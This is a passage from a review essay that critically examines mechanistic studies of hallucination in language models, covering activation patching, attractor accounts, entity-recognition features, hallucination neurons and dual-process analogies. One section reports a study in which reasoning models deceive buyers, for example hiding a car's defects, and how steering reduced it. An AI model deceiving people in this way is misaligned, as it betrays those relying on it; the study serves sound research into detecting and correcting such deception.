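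Something similar happened in preliminary experiments for *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, an April 2026 study by the independent researcher Gokturk Aytug Akarlar. A direction in the hidden states distinguished hallucinations from correct answers with about 80% accuracy. Removing this direction during generation did not prevent the hallucinations, and the signal returned in later layers within two or three steps. The model may have recovered the signal partly from the words it had already written, which would not strictly be self-repair. Either way, a fair test of whether an answer is fixed has to change several layers at once or keep the change in place for a while.

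### After the first word

The main experiments in that study concern recovery after the model has begun to write. Akarlar sampled 20 completions of each of 61 prompts from the 28-layer model Qwen2.5-1.5B. A program labelled each completion as correct, hallucinated or other by searching for certain words. For 27 prompts, at least two completions were correct and at least two were hallucinated. For example, the model completed "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" with the right answer, Naypyidaw, in 3 of 20 samples and with a hallucination, such as the former capital Yangon, in the other 17.

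Comparing runs from the same prompt is a strength of this design because differences between prompts can't explain why one run goes wrong and another doesn't. Mixed results were most common for prompts with a false premise, such as one that puts the Amazon in Europe. In the full list of results, 12 of these 14 prompts were mixed. (The summary table has 13, but its categories then add up to 28 instead of 27.) Of the 22 prompts about invented things, such as a "Krasnov Effect" in quantum mechanics, eight were mixed, and most of the others nearly always led to a hallucination.

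Akarlar then compared next-word probabilities in correct and hallucinated runs. Before the first word they were identical, because the prompt was the same. After the first word they differed clearly in 23 of the 25 prompts analysed. Akarlar interprets this as sudden commitment to one path, but by then the correct and hallucinated runs usually contain different words. A model that has just written "Yangon" should predict a different next word from one that has just written "Naypyidaw". Akarlar acknowledges that the method measures the consequences of the split between runs and not its cause.

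The central experiment swapped hidden states between correct and hallucinated runs. Just after the first word, Akarlar replaced the vector at the last position in one layer and let the model continue. "Correction" puts a vector from a correct run into a hallucinated one, and "corruption" does the reverse. Each condition had 24 trials, three for each of eight prompts.

Corruption succeeded in 68.5% of trials on average across layers, with a peak of 87.5% at layer 20. Correction averaged 16%, with a peak of 33.3% at layer 24. When the model answered the prompt again without a patch, it was right 10.4% of the time. Patches from a correct run of a different prompt, or from another hallucinated run of the same prompt, each gave 12.5%. Akarlar concludes from the large gap between corruption and correction that hallucinations are easy to enter and difficult to leave.

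### How well the asymmetry holds up

In this experiment, the probabilities for the second word match those of the source run whichever layer the researcher patches. Both runs have the same prompt, so the vectors at all earlier positions are the same. Once the last vector has been replaced, the remaining layers compute exactly what they computed in the source run. The choice of layer might still affect later words, because they can draw on what the layers below the patch computed about the original first word. The patch completely reverses the prediction for the second word by design, so the experiment can only test whether the text recovers afterwards.

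Patching a hallucinated run leaves the wrong first word in the text. If that word was "Yangon", the patched model has to continue from "Yangon" with probabilities meant for a text that begins "Naypyidaw". This makes a low correction rate unsurprising, and may help explain why 12.5% of the patched completions at layer 24 were neither correct nor hallucinated. It doesn't explain the asymmetry by itself, because corruption likewise leaves the right first word in the text.

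A more likely explanation is that these prompts usually led to hallucinations anyway. Across all 27 mixed prompts, 55% of completions in the full list of results were hallucinated and 32% were correct. The eight prompts used for patching were harder, and only 10.4% of their completions were correct. A completion that starts well may therefore often go wrong without any intervention. Akarlar ran the controls only for correction, so it is unclear how much of the 68.5% average comes from the patches. A test of this would let correct runs continue from their first word without a patch, or with a patch from an unrelated prompt.

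The highest correction rate, 33.3% at layer 24, is the best result from 28 layers. Its p-value against the unpatched baseline is 0.025, but that calculation doesn't account for the other 27 layers tested. If every layer had the same true correction rate of 16% and all trials were independent, the best of the 28 would reach 33.3% slightly more than half the time. There is no good reason to think that layer 24 is special, and Akarlar describes the results for individual layers as exploratory.

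Repeated measurements show how large the random variation is. The study gives four different correction rates for layer 20 at the first step after the fork, each based on 24 trials:

| Part of the study | Correction | Corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of layers | 20.8% | 87.5% |
| Comparison of steps | 29.2% | 58% to 67% over all steps |
| Comparison of longer and shorter patches | 12.5% | 58.3% |
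| Comparison with controls | 33.3% | Not tested |

The 33.3% may be the result for layer 24, since the two figures match. Even without it, the rates range from 12.5% to 29.2%, or three to seven successes. The highest corruption rate also did not recur in the other comparisons.

The evidence that correction needs a sustained intervention is weak. As Akarlar extended the patch at layer 20 from one step to four consecutive steps, the correction rate rose from 12.5% (three successes) to 33.3% (eight). Chance could easily produce that difference (p is about 0.17 by Fisher's exact test), and another measurement of the one-step patch had already reached 29.2%. The results are compatible with hallucinations being difficult for the model to recover from, but they don't establish that they are.

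### What the prompt determines

Akarlar also tested whether the model's state before it writes the first word predicts how often a prompt will lead to a hallucination. A linear probe at layer 15 predicted rates that had a correlation of 0.776 with the actual rates. None of 1,000 random shuffles of the labels produced a correlation as high. Akarlar takes this as a sign that the prompt already commits the model to one of a few "regimes", each with its own risk of hallucination.

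Within categories, however, the probe had little predictive power. The correlation was −0.05 for invented things and −0.20 for false premises. It was 0.45 for factual questions, but with 14 prompts this was not statistically significant (p = 0.066). The probe therefore mostly detects the kind of prompt, and some kinds lead to more hallucinations than others. It already reached 0.621 at layer 0, where the model has done very little processing.

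Unsupervised clustering gave much the same result. Five clusters explained 55% of the variation in hallucination rates, but they largely reproduced the categories, and one contained only false-premise prompts. A prompt that leads to both right and wrong answers doesn't determine which the model will give, even if it makes one more likely.

### Hallucination as an attractor

Akarlar explains the asymmetry with attractors, a concept from dynamical systems. An attractor is a state, or set of states, towards which a system moves from nearby starting points, and its basin is the set of starting points that lead there. If hallucination were an attractor with a deep basin, the model would return to the wrong answer after a small correction. To test this, a researcher would have to push hidden states slightly in many directions and check whether they return, because a difference between two success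 rates is much weaker evidence.

The comparison with a physical system is also loose. A marble in a bowl moves under the same forces at every moment, whereas a Transformer has only a few dozen layers, each with its own weights. During generation the same layers run repeatedly, but each new word changes the input.

Cherukuri and Varshney (2026), in *Hallucination Basins*, offer a mathematical argument for trapping. They average the hidden states from about 1,000 uninformative prompts, such as "The" or "Hello", to get a reference state for each layer. A hallucination basin is the region within a distance r of that state. If every layer reduces the distance to the reference state by at least a factor α below 1, then after n layers

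distance ≤ αⁿ × r

With α = 0.9, a state that enters the basin is at most 0.35r from the centre ten layers later. The calculation is correct, but the conclusion depends on the assumption that the layers contract in this way. Cherukuri and Varshney try to derive it for layers where attention is spread almost evenly, using

α = c × (1 + a + m)

Here a and m limit how strongly the outputs of attention and the MLP block respond to a change in the hidden state, and c is the rescaling factor. They assume that c is below 1, but trapping would need c to be below 1/(1 + a + m), which they don't show for any real model. For example, with c = 0.9, a = 0.3 and m = 0.5, α is 1.62, and the bound allows distances to grow.

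Their experiments use a somewhat different centre, the average of hidden states from hallucinated answers. Distances to this centre and to the average for factual answers separated hallucinated from factual answers very well on some tasks and hardly at all on others. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark, the AUROC was 0.98 for three small models but 0.57 for Llama 3.1 8B. On TruthfulQA, it was between 0.61 and 0.77 for the small models and 0.94 for Llama 3.1 8B. On a third set, the small Llama model reached a perfect score at layer 1, which suggests the method picked up superficial differences between the texts.

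Cherukuri and Varshney also moved factual states towards the hallucination centre, which raised the estimated probability of hallucination. But the estimate came from a classifier trained to distinguish the same two groups of hidden states. Moving a state towards one group's average will normally raise the classifier's score for that group, whether or not the model's answer becomes false. They tested the intervention inside the model, where it does affect the output, on only five prompts. They also counted how often hidden states left the basin after entering it, but this count, like the persistently low score in DST, describes undisturbed runs.

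A third study uses the same vocabulary for almost the opposite account. Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete (2026), in *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory*, propose that facts the model has learned have basins, and that a model hallucinates when the question has no basin of its own. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to memorise five-digit codes for 1,600 invented entities, so they knew exactly which facts it had learned. For each entity they averaged the last layer's hidden states over different wordings of the question, which gave a centre m. The margin of a new question with hidden state h is the distance to the nearest centre:

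margin = smallest value of ‖h − m‖ over all the entities

The margin was below 32 for correctly recalled codes and above 104 for entities the model had never seen. It also separated right from wrong answers perfectly on 196 ordinary factual questions, for which the researchers had added no training. Output entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, had an AUROC of only 0.622 on those questions.

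The hallucinations in this experiment lay far from all the centres, which doesn't fit the idea of a deep basin for wrong answers. The account based on missing basins doesn't fit perfectly either, because Liang and colleagues found that 31 of 60 questions about unseen entities ended up in the basin of some memorised entity while the model wrote its answer. The other 29 never settled. The margin is only a distance to an average, so it can show that a question resembles one the model has learned, but not that the state would return after a disturbance.

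Liang and colleagues tested conflicts between memory and context separately, by taking a model trained to recall codes from many wordings and putting a different code in the prompt. The first digit matched the memorised code in about 77% of cases, but accuracy fell almost to chance by the fifth digit, while the output's entropy hardly changed. The model had the right code in its weights and often began correctly, so in these cases the error developed over several tokens. The margin was a poor predictor here, with an AUROC below 0.75.

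One account places hallucinations in a stable basin, another near an uninformative default state, and the third outside all the basins. They cover different kinds of error, so each could be right about some cases. But "attractor" so far mainly describes where hidden states lie, and none of the three studies shows that a wrong answer becomes impossible to correct.

### Measuring recovery as the text grows

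The most direct way to find out whether a model can recover is to let it continue many times from the same point. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, did this for deception. They placed four reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, in situations where misleading someone would pay, such as selling a car with hidden defects. They cut each chain of reasoning after a given sentence, sampled 50 continuations and calculated

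deception rate after sentence k = deceptive continuations / 50

A sentence marks a commitment if it raises this rate by more than 0.3. With 50 samples, that is roughly three standard errors, so it would rarely happen by chance. To save computation, they tested about 15 points in each text, concentrated where the rate changed most.

Depending on the model, 16% to 58% of the deceptive texts contained a sharp commitment. On average, the first came 57% to 67% of the way through the reasoning. The probability of deception could also fall sharply, and Merrill and Srivastava found such drops in 21% to 71% of the honest texts. A jump from 0.2 to 0.6 would count as a commitment, although 40% of the continuations would still be honest. Despite the paper's title, a commitment by this measure is a large change in probability and need not be a point of no return.

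They also intervened just before the commitment sentence. In R1-Distill Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, they steered selected attention heads towards honesty for the next 50 tokens and then stopped. The average deception rate fell from 63.0% to 51.9%, though they note that the model could still commit to deception later. A brief correction therefore had a modest but lasting effect in some cases.

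The method doesn't depend on the kind of error, so it could also be used on hallucinations. These differ from deception because a seller who hides a defect knows about it, whereas a model that names the wrong capital may not have the right one available. A researcher could cut the Myanmar answer just after "Yangon", sample 50 continuations and count how many correct the error. Sampling after a correct first word instead, and counting the continuations that introduce an error, would show how often an answer that starts well goes wrong without any patch.

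## Does the model hold the right answer when it gives the wrong one?

A model can correct a factual error only if it has learned the right answer. Qwen2.5-1.5B usually named the wrong city as the capital of Myanmar, but it sometimes named the right one, so it had probably learned the answer. For many other errors, the right answer never appears in the output, and researchers have to look for it inside the network. Their estimates of how often it is there range from about 3% to 78% of errors, mainly because they disagree about what counts as having the answer.

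### Retrieval and selection

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to sort errors by their internal cause in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*. They built on research that divided the recall of a fact into two steps. First, MLP blocks in the early and middle layers add information about the subject to the vector at the subject's last token. Attention in later layers then moves the relevant information to the end of the prompt. For "The capital city of France is", the first step might retrieve Paris, the euro and wine, and the second would select Paris. An error can occur because the first step fails to retrieve the right answer or because the second fails to select it.

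Yu and colleagues gave three models about 80,000 fill-in-the-blank prompts, each with a single right answer. To classify the errors, they applied the logit lens to the output of every MLP block at the subject's last token and recorded the right answer's best rank across layers. If that rank was in the top 1% of the vocabulary (the top 320 of 32,000 tokens for Llama 2), they counted the answer as retrieved and the error as a selection failure. The right answer also met this threshold for most of the prompts that the models answered correctly.

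| Model | Accuracy | Retrieval failures (share of errors) | Selection failures (share of errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 50% | 22% | 78% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 25% | 30% | 70% |
| GPT-J 6B | 27% | 67% | 33% |

The threshold is lenient. If a token's rank were random and independent in each of 32 layers, the token would reach the top 1% in at least one layer about 28% of the time. Real ranks aren't random, but a city might rank highly just because the subject is a country and the model associates countries with cities. A good baseline would be how often a wrong city passes the same threshold.

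The large share of retrieval failures in GPT-J is also hard to interpret. Yu and colleagues suggest that GPT-J has less general knowledge than the more recent models, but its accuracy was slightly higher than Pythia's. The logit lens may simply work less well on GPT-J's MLP outputs.

Yu and colleagues also ran a variant of causal tracing on the wrong answers. They kept the cases where noise on the subject shifted the model's preference towards the right answer, then swapped single MLP or attention outputs between the noisy and original runs to measure how much each contributed to the error. The largest effects came from lower-layer MLP blocks at the subject for retrieval failures, and from upper-layer attention at the end of the prompt for selection failures.

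The noise result agrees with the classification and doesn't use the lens to measure the effects, so it is the best evidence for two kinds of error. But it covers only errors that noise could reverse, and noise may work by weakening a strong association with the wrong answer, without helping the model retrieve the right one. Noise failed to reverse the preference in 86% of attempts for retrieval failures and 45% for selection failures, as expected if the model is closer to preferring the right answer in a selection failure.

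Yu and colleagues report slightly higher entropy, and so less certainty, when selection failed than when retrieval failed (4.76 against 4.54). This contradicts their statement that the models were less certain when retrieval failed.

### Recognising a name

Before the model can retrieve a fact about an entity, it may need to recognise the name. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for features in Gemma 2 that distinguish names the model recognises from names it doesn't. They asked the model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every question about it wrong.

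They then used sparse autoencoders to find features at the last token of the name. The score for a known-entity feature was

separation = share of known entities that activate it − share of unknown entities that activate it

A feature active for 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85, the difference between the two rates. Ferrando and colleagues ranked features by their lowest score across the four types of entity and chose the highest, which favours features that work for all four. The best feature for known entities responded to "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". The best one for unknown entities responded to "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". In the two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, the scores rose until about layer 9 of 26 and then levelled off.

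On 100 questions about unknown entities, adding the unknown-entity feature raised refusals to almost 100%, while adding the known-entity feature reduced them only slightly. The added vectors were about twice as long as the hidden state itself, so the size of these effects is weak evidence of how the model normally works. The researchers also ran a more informative test, in which they altered the weights so that no component could write along the unknown-entity direction. Refusals then fell sharply, which suggests that the model normally relies on this direction to refuse. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B.

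The same features also affect recall. Some attention heads in the later layers fetch facts from the position of the name, and they attend to that position more when the entity is known. Adding the unknown-entity feature reduced this attention even for known entities. A selection failure in a late attention head could therefore start with a recognition error in the middle layers. Yu and colleagues' classification would assign this failure to the later step, although its cause came earlier.

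*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Michael Batkin is an invented name. Without the chat format, the model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", but in the chat format it declined to answer. The "can't answer" features received input from features active in any conversation with the assistant, so the model refuses unless features for familiar names or known answers suppress the "can't answer" features.

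To test this, the Anthropic researchers strengthened the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt, and the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. When they weakened those features in a prompt about Michael Jordan, the model sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" instead of "Basketball". But strengthening the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and most of the interventions had to be very strong to have an effect. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

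The two sets of experiments give conflicting evidence about which signal matters more. In Gemma 2, adding the unknown-entity feature had a large effect and adding the known-entity feature a small one. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the known-answer features were enough to cause a hallucination, but the unknown-name features did not cause a refusal. The features may not be equivalent, since the groups found them with different tools. Training may also have connected recognition to refusal differently in the two models.

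A false sense of recognition can explain some hallucinations. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which is famous but not by him. The model declined when asked about the less famous Josh Batson. The known-answer features were weakly active in the Karpathy prompt, and substantially suppressing them made the model refuse. It apparently recognised Karpathy's name and began to answer without having a paper ready.

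Suppressing the features made the model refuse to answer rather than give a correct title, so the experiment does not establish whether the model had learned the title of a real Karpathy paper. The mechanism influences whether the model answers, but something else must determine which title it gives.

The refusal features also don't simply measure whether the model knows the answer. In another Anthropic example on the Transformer Circuits Thread, an "I don't know" feature became more active when the model played a small child, even though the model could normally answer the question. A model can also show signs of doubt but answer anyway. After excluding all refusals, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in an earlier Gemma model that distinguished right from wrong answers before the answer began, with an AUROC of 0.73. The feature was also active in news text such as "The cause of the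 fire remains under investigation". This fits the evidence from Ruscio and Thompson that information about uncertainty often has little effect on the output.

### Neurons associated with hallucination

If a few components controlled whether the model answers without knowing, they would be an attractive target for intervention. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, searched for such components among the individual neurons of the MLP blocks. They sampled ten answers to each of many trivia questions and kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. For each neuron they calculated

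contribution = length of the neuron's output vector / length of the MLP block's total output vector

and averaged it over the words that stated the answer. They then trained a linear classifier with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. The neurons with positive weights, which they call H-neurons, made up at most 0.035% of the total in the six models.

The classifiers worked fairly well. On trivia questions, they were 70% to 84% accurate, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers using the same number of random neurons. They also worked on biomedical questions. For questions about invented things, accuracy reached 97% in Llama 3.3 70B, but in Llama 3.1 8B it was 43%, below the 51% for random neurons.

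Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activity of these neurons by factors between 0 and 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading text, give up right answers when challenged and comply with harmful requests. The researchers interpret this as over-compliance, a tendency to give users what they ask for even when that means saying something false. On this view, the neurons affect the decision to answer and contain little information about the answer itself.

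In one of these tests, the prompt contained a false claim, and the researchers counted following it as over-compliance. But following the text was the right response to the prompts by Lepori and colleagues that renamed Egypt's capital. Strengthening the same neurons might therefore cause factual errors while preventing context errors.

Later work weakened the idea that these are *the* hallucination neurons. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained classifiers in six areas for each of five models. The classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.783 in the area they were trained on and 0.563 in the others, only a little better than guessing. They conclude that different kinds of knowledge involve different neurons. However, the areas included judging the sentiment of financial news, making moral judgements and spotting vulnerable code. A wrong label in one of these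 tasks is quite different from an invented fact, so the poor transfer may come from the differences between tasks.

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, tested only factual questions and found better transfer. In Gemma 3 4B, a classifier trained on trivia reached an AUROC of 0.868 on biomedical questions and 0.721 on questions from web searches. But the classifier's choice of neurons mattered little. Of the 22 neurons selected across the three data sets, none was selected for all three, and 19 were highly correlated with at least one neuron that the classifier had left out.

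This is because when two neurons carry nearly the same information, the penalty tends to keep one and drop the other, and a small change in the data can reverse the choice. The listed neurons are therefore examples from a larger group. The same problem affects Vaddi and Vaddi's conclusion, because two classifiers can select different neurons even when the underlying signal is the same.

When Cavus and colleagues silenced the selected neurons in Gemma 3 4B, accuracy on trivia fell from 49.6% to 47.2%. Silencing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. If the selected neurons mainly caused wrong answers, silencing them should have raised accuracy. The fall could still fit the over-compliance account, because the researchers counted refusals as wrong. Separating refusals from wrong answers would test this. The researchers also did not check whether silencing the neurons damaged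 the model's other abilities.

### Probability on the right answer

All these studies look for knowledge or recognition before the output. A more direct approach is to measure how much probability the model gives the right answer when it answers wrongly. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) did this in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*. They measured it at the commitment step, which they take to be the first token when instruction-tuned models answer short questions.

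An answer can have several accepted names, and each can begin with a different token. If S is the set of first tokens of all the accepted names, then

probability mass = sum of P(token) over the tokens in S

In their example, the right answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow:

| First token | Probability | Begins an accepted name? |
|---|---|---|
| Mos | 0.312 | No |
| Saint | 0.244 | Yes |
| C | 0.131 | Yes |
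| St | 0.115 | Yes |
| Other accepted forms | 0.011 | Yes |

The tokens that could begin the right answer have a total probability of 0.501, well above the 0.312 for "Mos". But greedy decoding always outputs the single most likely token, so the model begins with "Mos" and gets the question wrong. The total somewhat overstates the support for the cathedral, because "C" could begin many other answers. Without "C", the total is 0.370, still higher than the probability of "Mos".

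Yeom and colleagues call an error a commitment failure if the right answer had a probability mass of at least 0.2. They put 3,000 short factual questions to each model. The share of such errors rose with model size in both families they tested:

| Instruction-tuned model | Wrong answers | Commitment failures (share of errors) | First token matches no accepted name (share of errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
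| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 2,751 | 16% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 2,117 | 32% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1,908 | 41% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,559 | 16% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,018 | 33% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1,659 | 47% | 10.2% |

They summarise this by saying that larger models more often fail on questions whose answers they know. The rise remained when they set the threshold at 0.1, 0.3 or 0.4 instead of 0.2. But 0.2 is a weak test of knowledge, because a model guessing among five equally plausible painters would give each of them a probability of 0.2.

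### Adam Smith and Adam Levine

The last column of the table is much lower because most commitment failures start with a correct first token. Suppose the answer is Adam Smith and the model writes "Adam Levine". The token "Adam" begins an accepted name, so all of its probability counts towards Adam Smith, even if the model was always going to write "Adam Levine". About four fifths of the commitment failures across the nine instruction-tuned models were like this. In the rest, the model gave the right answer a probability mass of at least 0.2 but began with a token that matched none of its names. These strict cases made up 3% to 10% of all errors.

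In 262 of Qwen3.5 9B's 667 commitment failures, the first tokens that fitted the right answer had a total probability of at least 0.8. All other first tokens together had at most 0.2, so the model almost certainly began its wrong answer with a token that also fitted the right one, and went wrong later. A probability of 0.8 for "Adam" does not show that the model gave "Adam Smith" a probability of 0.8. A researcher would have to calculate the probability of the whole name.

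Some errors share more than one token with the right answer. In the largest tuned models, about 80% of the answers that began correctly and then diverged also had a second token that fitted an accepted name. Yeom and colleagues interpret this as commitment to a whole phrase, and their example is the answer "George Washington Carver" when the right answer is "George Washington". But they mark answers by substring matching, which would normally accept "George Washington Carver" because it contains "George Washington". Checking these cases by hand would show how many are real errors and how many are right answers in a form missing from the list of accepted names.

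Even in the strict cases, the right answer was rarely the model's first choice split between several spellings, as it was for Saint Basil's. Yeom and colleagues grouped tokens with the same meaning and chose the group with the highest total probability. This corrected only 2.4% of the strict cases in the tuned Llama 3.1 70B and 1.8% in Qwen2.5 72B, or about six answers in total. In these models, one name usually held almost all the probability of the right answer. The right answer was a serious candidate, but the wrong token was typically about one and a half times as likely as all the accepted names together.

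In Qwen3.5 9B, the most likely accepted name had an average probability of 0.26 in the strict failures and 0.78 in correct answers, mostly because the correct answers had more total support to begin with. An appendix reports that total support averaged about 0.26 in the failures and 0.79 in the correct answers. The paper first describes the two groups as matched for total support, which would suggest that the failures spread the same probability over more names, but both groups only had to pass the minimum of 0.2.

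Yeom and colleagues attribute the rise with model size to instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model, which only predicts text, into an assistant. As evidence, they report that the probability of the wrong first token in the strict cases rose from 0.31 to 0.57 across the tuned Qwen models and from 0.33 to 0.49 across the tuned Llama models, but stayed near 0.3 in most of the base models.

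That is good evidence that tuning makes large models more confident in these errors, but not that it makes the errors more common. Among the largest models, commitment failures made up 42% of errors in the base Qwen and 41% in the tuned one, and 40% and 47% for Llama. The strict share was also nearly the same in both versions, at about 6% for Qwen and 10% to 11% for Llama. The smallest Qwen had almost the same rate in both versions, at 15% and 16%. The base Qwen models with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters had rates of 2% or less, but they usually began with a line break, so their first token indicated little about their answer.

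It is unclear whether any of this extends to longer answers, because the paper contradicts itself. In one experiment, Qwen3.5 9B had to answer in a full sentence, and the probability mass on the right answer was measured at the word where the answer appears. In hallucinations, the average was 0.77 according to the main text but essentially zero according to the appendix.

The share of cases in which the model has learned the right answer may also be higher than the strict share, because a fact can be stored in the weights and still have almost no probability in response to one particular wording. Yeom and colleagues cite *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon and colleagues, 2026), which tested models' answers to questions about the same facts and found that even leading models fail more often at recalling facts than at storing them.

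### Where a factual error begins

These results make it unlikely that all hallucinations begin at the same point. An error can begin in the lower MLP blocks if they don't retrieve the fact, in the middle layers if the model recognises a name without having the requested fact, or in later attention heads if they fail to select a fact the model has retrieved. If a model really does switch from Adam Smith to Adam Levine after writing "Adam", the error begins in a later run through the layers, so tracing how the model produced the first token would not show where the error began.

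Averaging over different kinds of error could produce a turning point that fits none of them. The average would also depend on the choice of questions, since obscure subjects probably cause more retrieval failures and famous names more false recognition. To compare models, researchers would first have to estimate the commitment layer separately for each kind of error.

The most useful next step would be to apply several of these methods to the same errors. If the retrieval failures identified by Yu and colleagues are real, the right answer should rarely have much probability at the output, and suppressing the features for familiar names should make the model refuse. In a selection failure, increasing the later heads' attention to the subject should sometimes restore the right answer. If both kinds of error responded in the same way, the distinction between retrieval and selection would probably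 be more an artifact of the logit lens than a property of the model.

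## Are there separate fast associative and slow contextual pathways?

If a model has the right answer available but gives a different one, the other answer must have had more support. In 2025, Bhatia and colleagues used dual-process theory from psychology to propose that this support comes from a fast associative pathway, and that a hallucination occurs when it outweighs a slow contextual one. Psychologists have argued for decades about what evidence could show that two processes exist, and much of that argument applies to language models too.

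### Two kinds of thinking

The best-known version of the theory comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. *Of 2 Minds*, an excerpt from his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, describes two systems. System 1 works automatically and quickly, for example when someone sees anger in a face or completes the phrase "bread and". System 2 does effortful work, such as multiplying 17 by 24, which takes several steps and requires holding intermediate results in memory. System 1 can't be switched off, but System 2 can overrule it and usually makes the final decision. Kahneman calls both systems "fictitious characters" and says sentences about them describe behaviour without explaining it.

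Explaining hallucinations by two pathways requires a stricter definition than "fast" and "slow". Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, distinguish Type 1 processes, which run on their own once triggered, from Type 2 processes, which need working memory and make hypothetical thinking possible. They treat other familiar contrasts, such as fast and slow, parallel and serial, or associative and rule-based, as typical but not necessary features. They reject the assumptions that a fast process must be Type 1 and that Type 1 processes cause all errors.

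Their discussion of evidence is particularly relevant to hallucinations. In experiments from 1983, people judged whether a conclusion followed from two premises. Most accepted an invalid argument whose conclusion was that some addictive things are not cigarettes. Few accepted an argument of exactly the same form whose conclusion was that some millionaires are not rich. The acceptance rates were:

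| Argument | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid | 71% | 10% |

Averaging over rows and columns separates the two influences:

effect of logic = (89 + 56)/2 − (71 + 10)/2 = 32 points

effect of belief = (89 + 71)/2 − (56 + 10)/2 = 47 points

Both logic and belief clearly matter, but a single process that weighs the two could produce the same table. Evans and Stanovich accept this and rely instead on experiments that interfere with one type of thinking. When people had little time, or had to remember something else during the task, the effect of logic shrank and the effect of belief grew. If either constraint had only made the task harder, people would have guessed more and both effects would have shrunk.

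Critics object that the paired features don't reliably occur together. In *The Insidious Number Two*, Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) say no one has shown that consciousness, efficiency, intention and control are correlated in the way the two types require. One of their examples is a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but the first answer that comes to mind is 10 cents. This response is partly automatic and partly deliberate. As quoted in the online essay *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*, Melnikoff and Bargh point out that people can't control it, yet it occurs only to people who intend to solve the puzzle.

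Pennycook, De Neys and colleagues, a group that includes Evans and Stanovich, replied that the theory needs only one defining difference and that the other features need not occur together. Melnikoff and Bargh answered that a feature correlated with nothing else predicts nothing. That claim goes too far, because a definition based on working memory does predict what happens when people have to remember something else. Melnikoff and Bargh also quoted passages in which the same defenders describe Type 1 processes as fast, autonomous and high in capacity. But both sides now agree that one feature can't simply be inferred from another, so evidence that a process is associative is not evidence that it is fast.

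### From two pathways to one drift

In the 2025 version of their paper, Bhatia and colleagues linked the two pathways to the two parts of a Transformer layer, with MLP blocks supplying stored associations and attention composing a meaning from the context. This division fits the evidence that MLP blocks store facts. It also fits the architecture, in which only attention can carry information from "concert" to "bass".

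They offered System 1 and System 2 only as an analogy, and said that they had not causally isolated the two pathways and were not claiming a strict division of labour between MLP blocks and attention. The analogy is also loose because, in the lists that Evans and Stanovich discuss, "contextualised" is a typical feature of the fast type and "abstract" of the slow one. This is partly a difference in vocabulary, since psychologists use "contextualised" to mean tied to concrete content, but it also shows that the two theories share little beyond their names.

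The March 2026 revision replaces the two pathways with a single process, in which the hidden state at the answer position drifts towards concepts that often occur together in training text. Bhatia and colleagues say that in the Elon Ganor example, the description of Ganor itself activated the associations with Musk, and that the model didn't ignore the prompt.

This example fits the original proposal poorly because the words that should have led a contextual pathway to Ganor are the same words that triggered the association with Musk, so the two pathways would have had the same input. The drift account avoids this problem because it is a weaker claim. Either one mechanism or two could make a hidden state drift in this way, so evidence of drift doesn't help decide between them.

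### What "fast" can mean in a Transformer

Every token passes through every layer, so a model takes the same time to answer a given prompt whether it says "Yes" from a learned association or "No" based on the evidence. If one pathway is faster, it must be faster in some sense other than running time.

The evidence is mixed on whether contextual information takes effect in later layers than learned associations, even among experiments that changed the model instead of only observing it. Halawi and colleagues found that late layers of GPT-J copy false labels from the prompt. This fits a slow contextual pathway, although here the context misled the model. The blocking experiment by Lepori and colleagues suggests that context might take effect earlier, since Gemma 2 needed the cue only in about the first half of its layers. Which kind of information arrives first seems to depend on the task.

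A pathway could also be fast because it needs fewer steps in sequence. Under the race-conditions hypothesis, the cue in the bass prompt takes two steps to reach the question tokens, because it goes through "bass", whereas the habitual link with fish takes only one. But association doesn't have this advantage in every prompt. If a prompt says that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital, the model can copy "London" from the prompt but has to retrieve "Warsaw" from its weights, so the contextual answer could easily need fewer steps than the memorised one.

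Finally, a fast answer could be one that the model gives without written reasoning. When the model reasons in writing, it can record an intermediate result and read it back later, so the text partly serves as working memory. This makes the distinction the closest match to Evans and Stanovich's definition, but it has little to do with DST, which traces a single run. The same weights produce both the quick answer and the long one, and the reasoning can be any length, so Evans and Stanovich would probably call this a difference in mode, their term for styles of thinking that vary continuously, rather than a difference in type of process.

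### When memory and the prompt disagree

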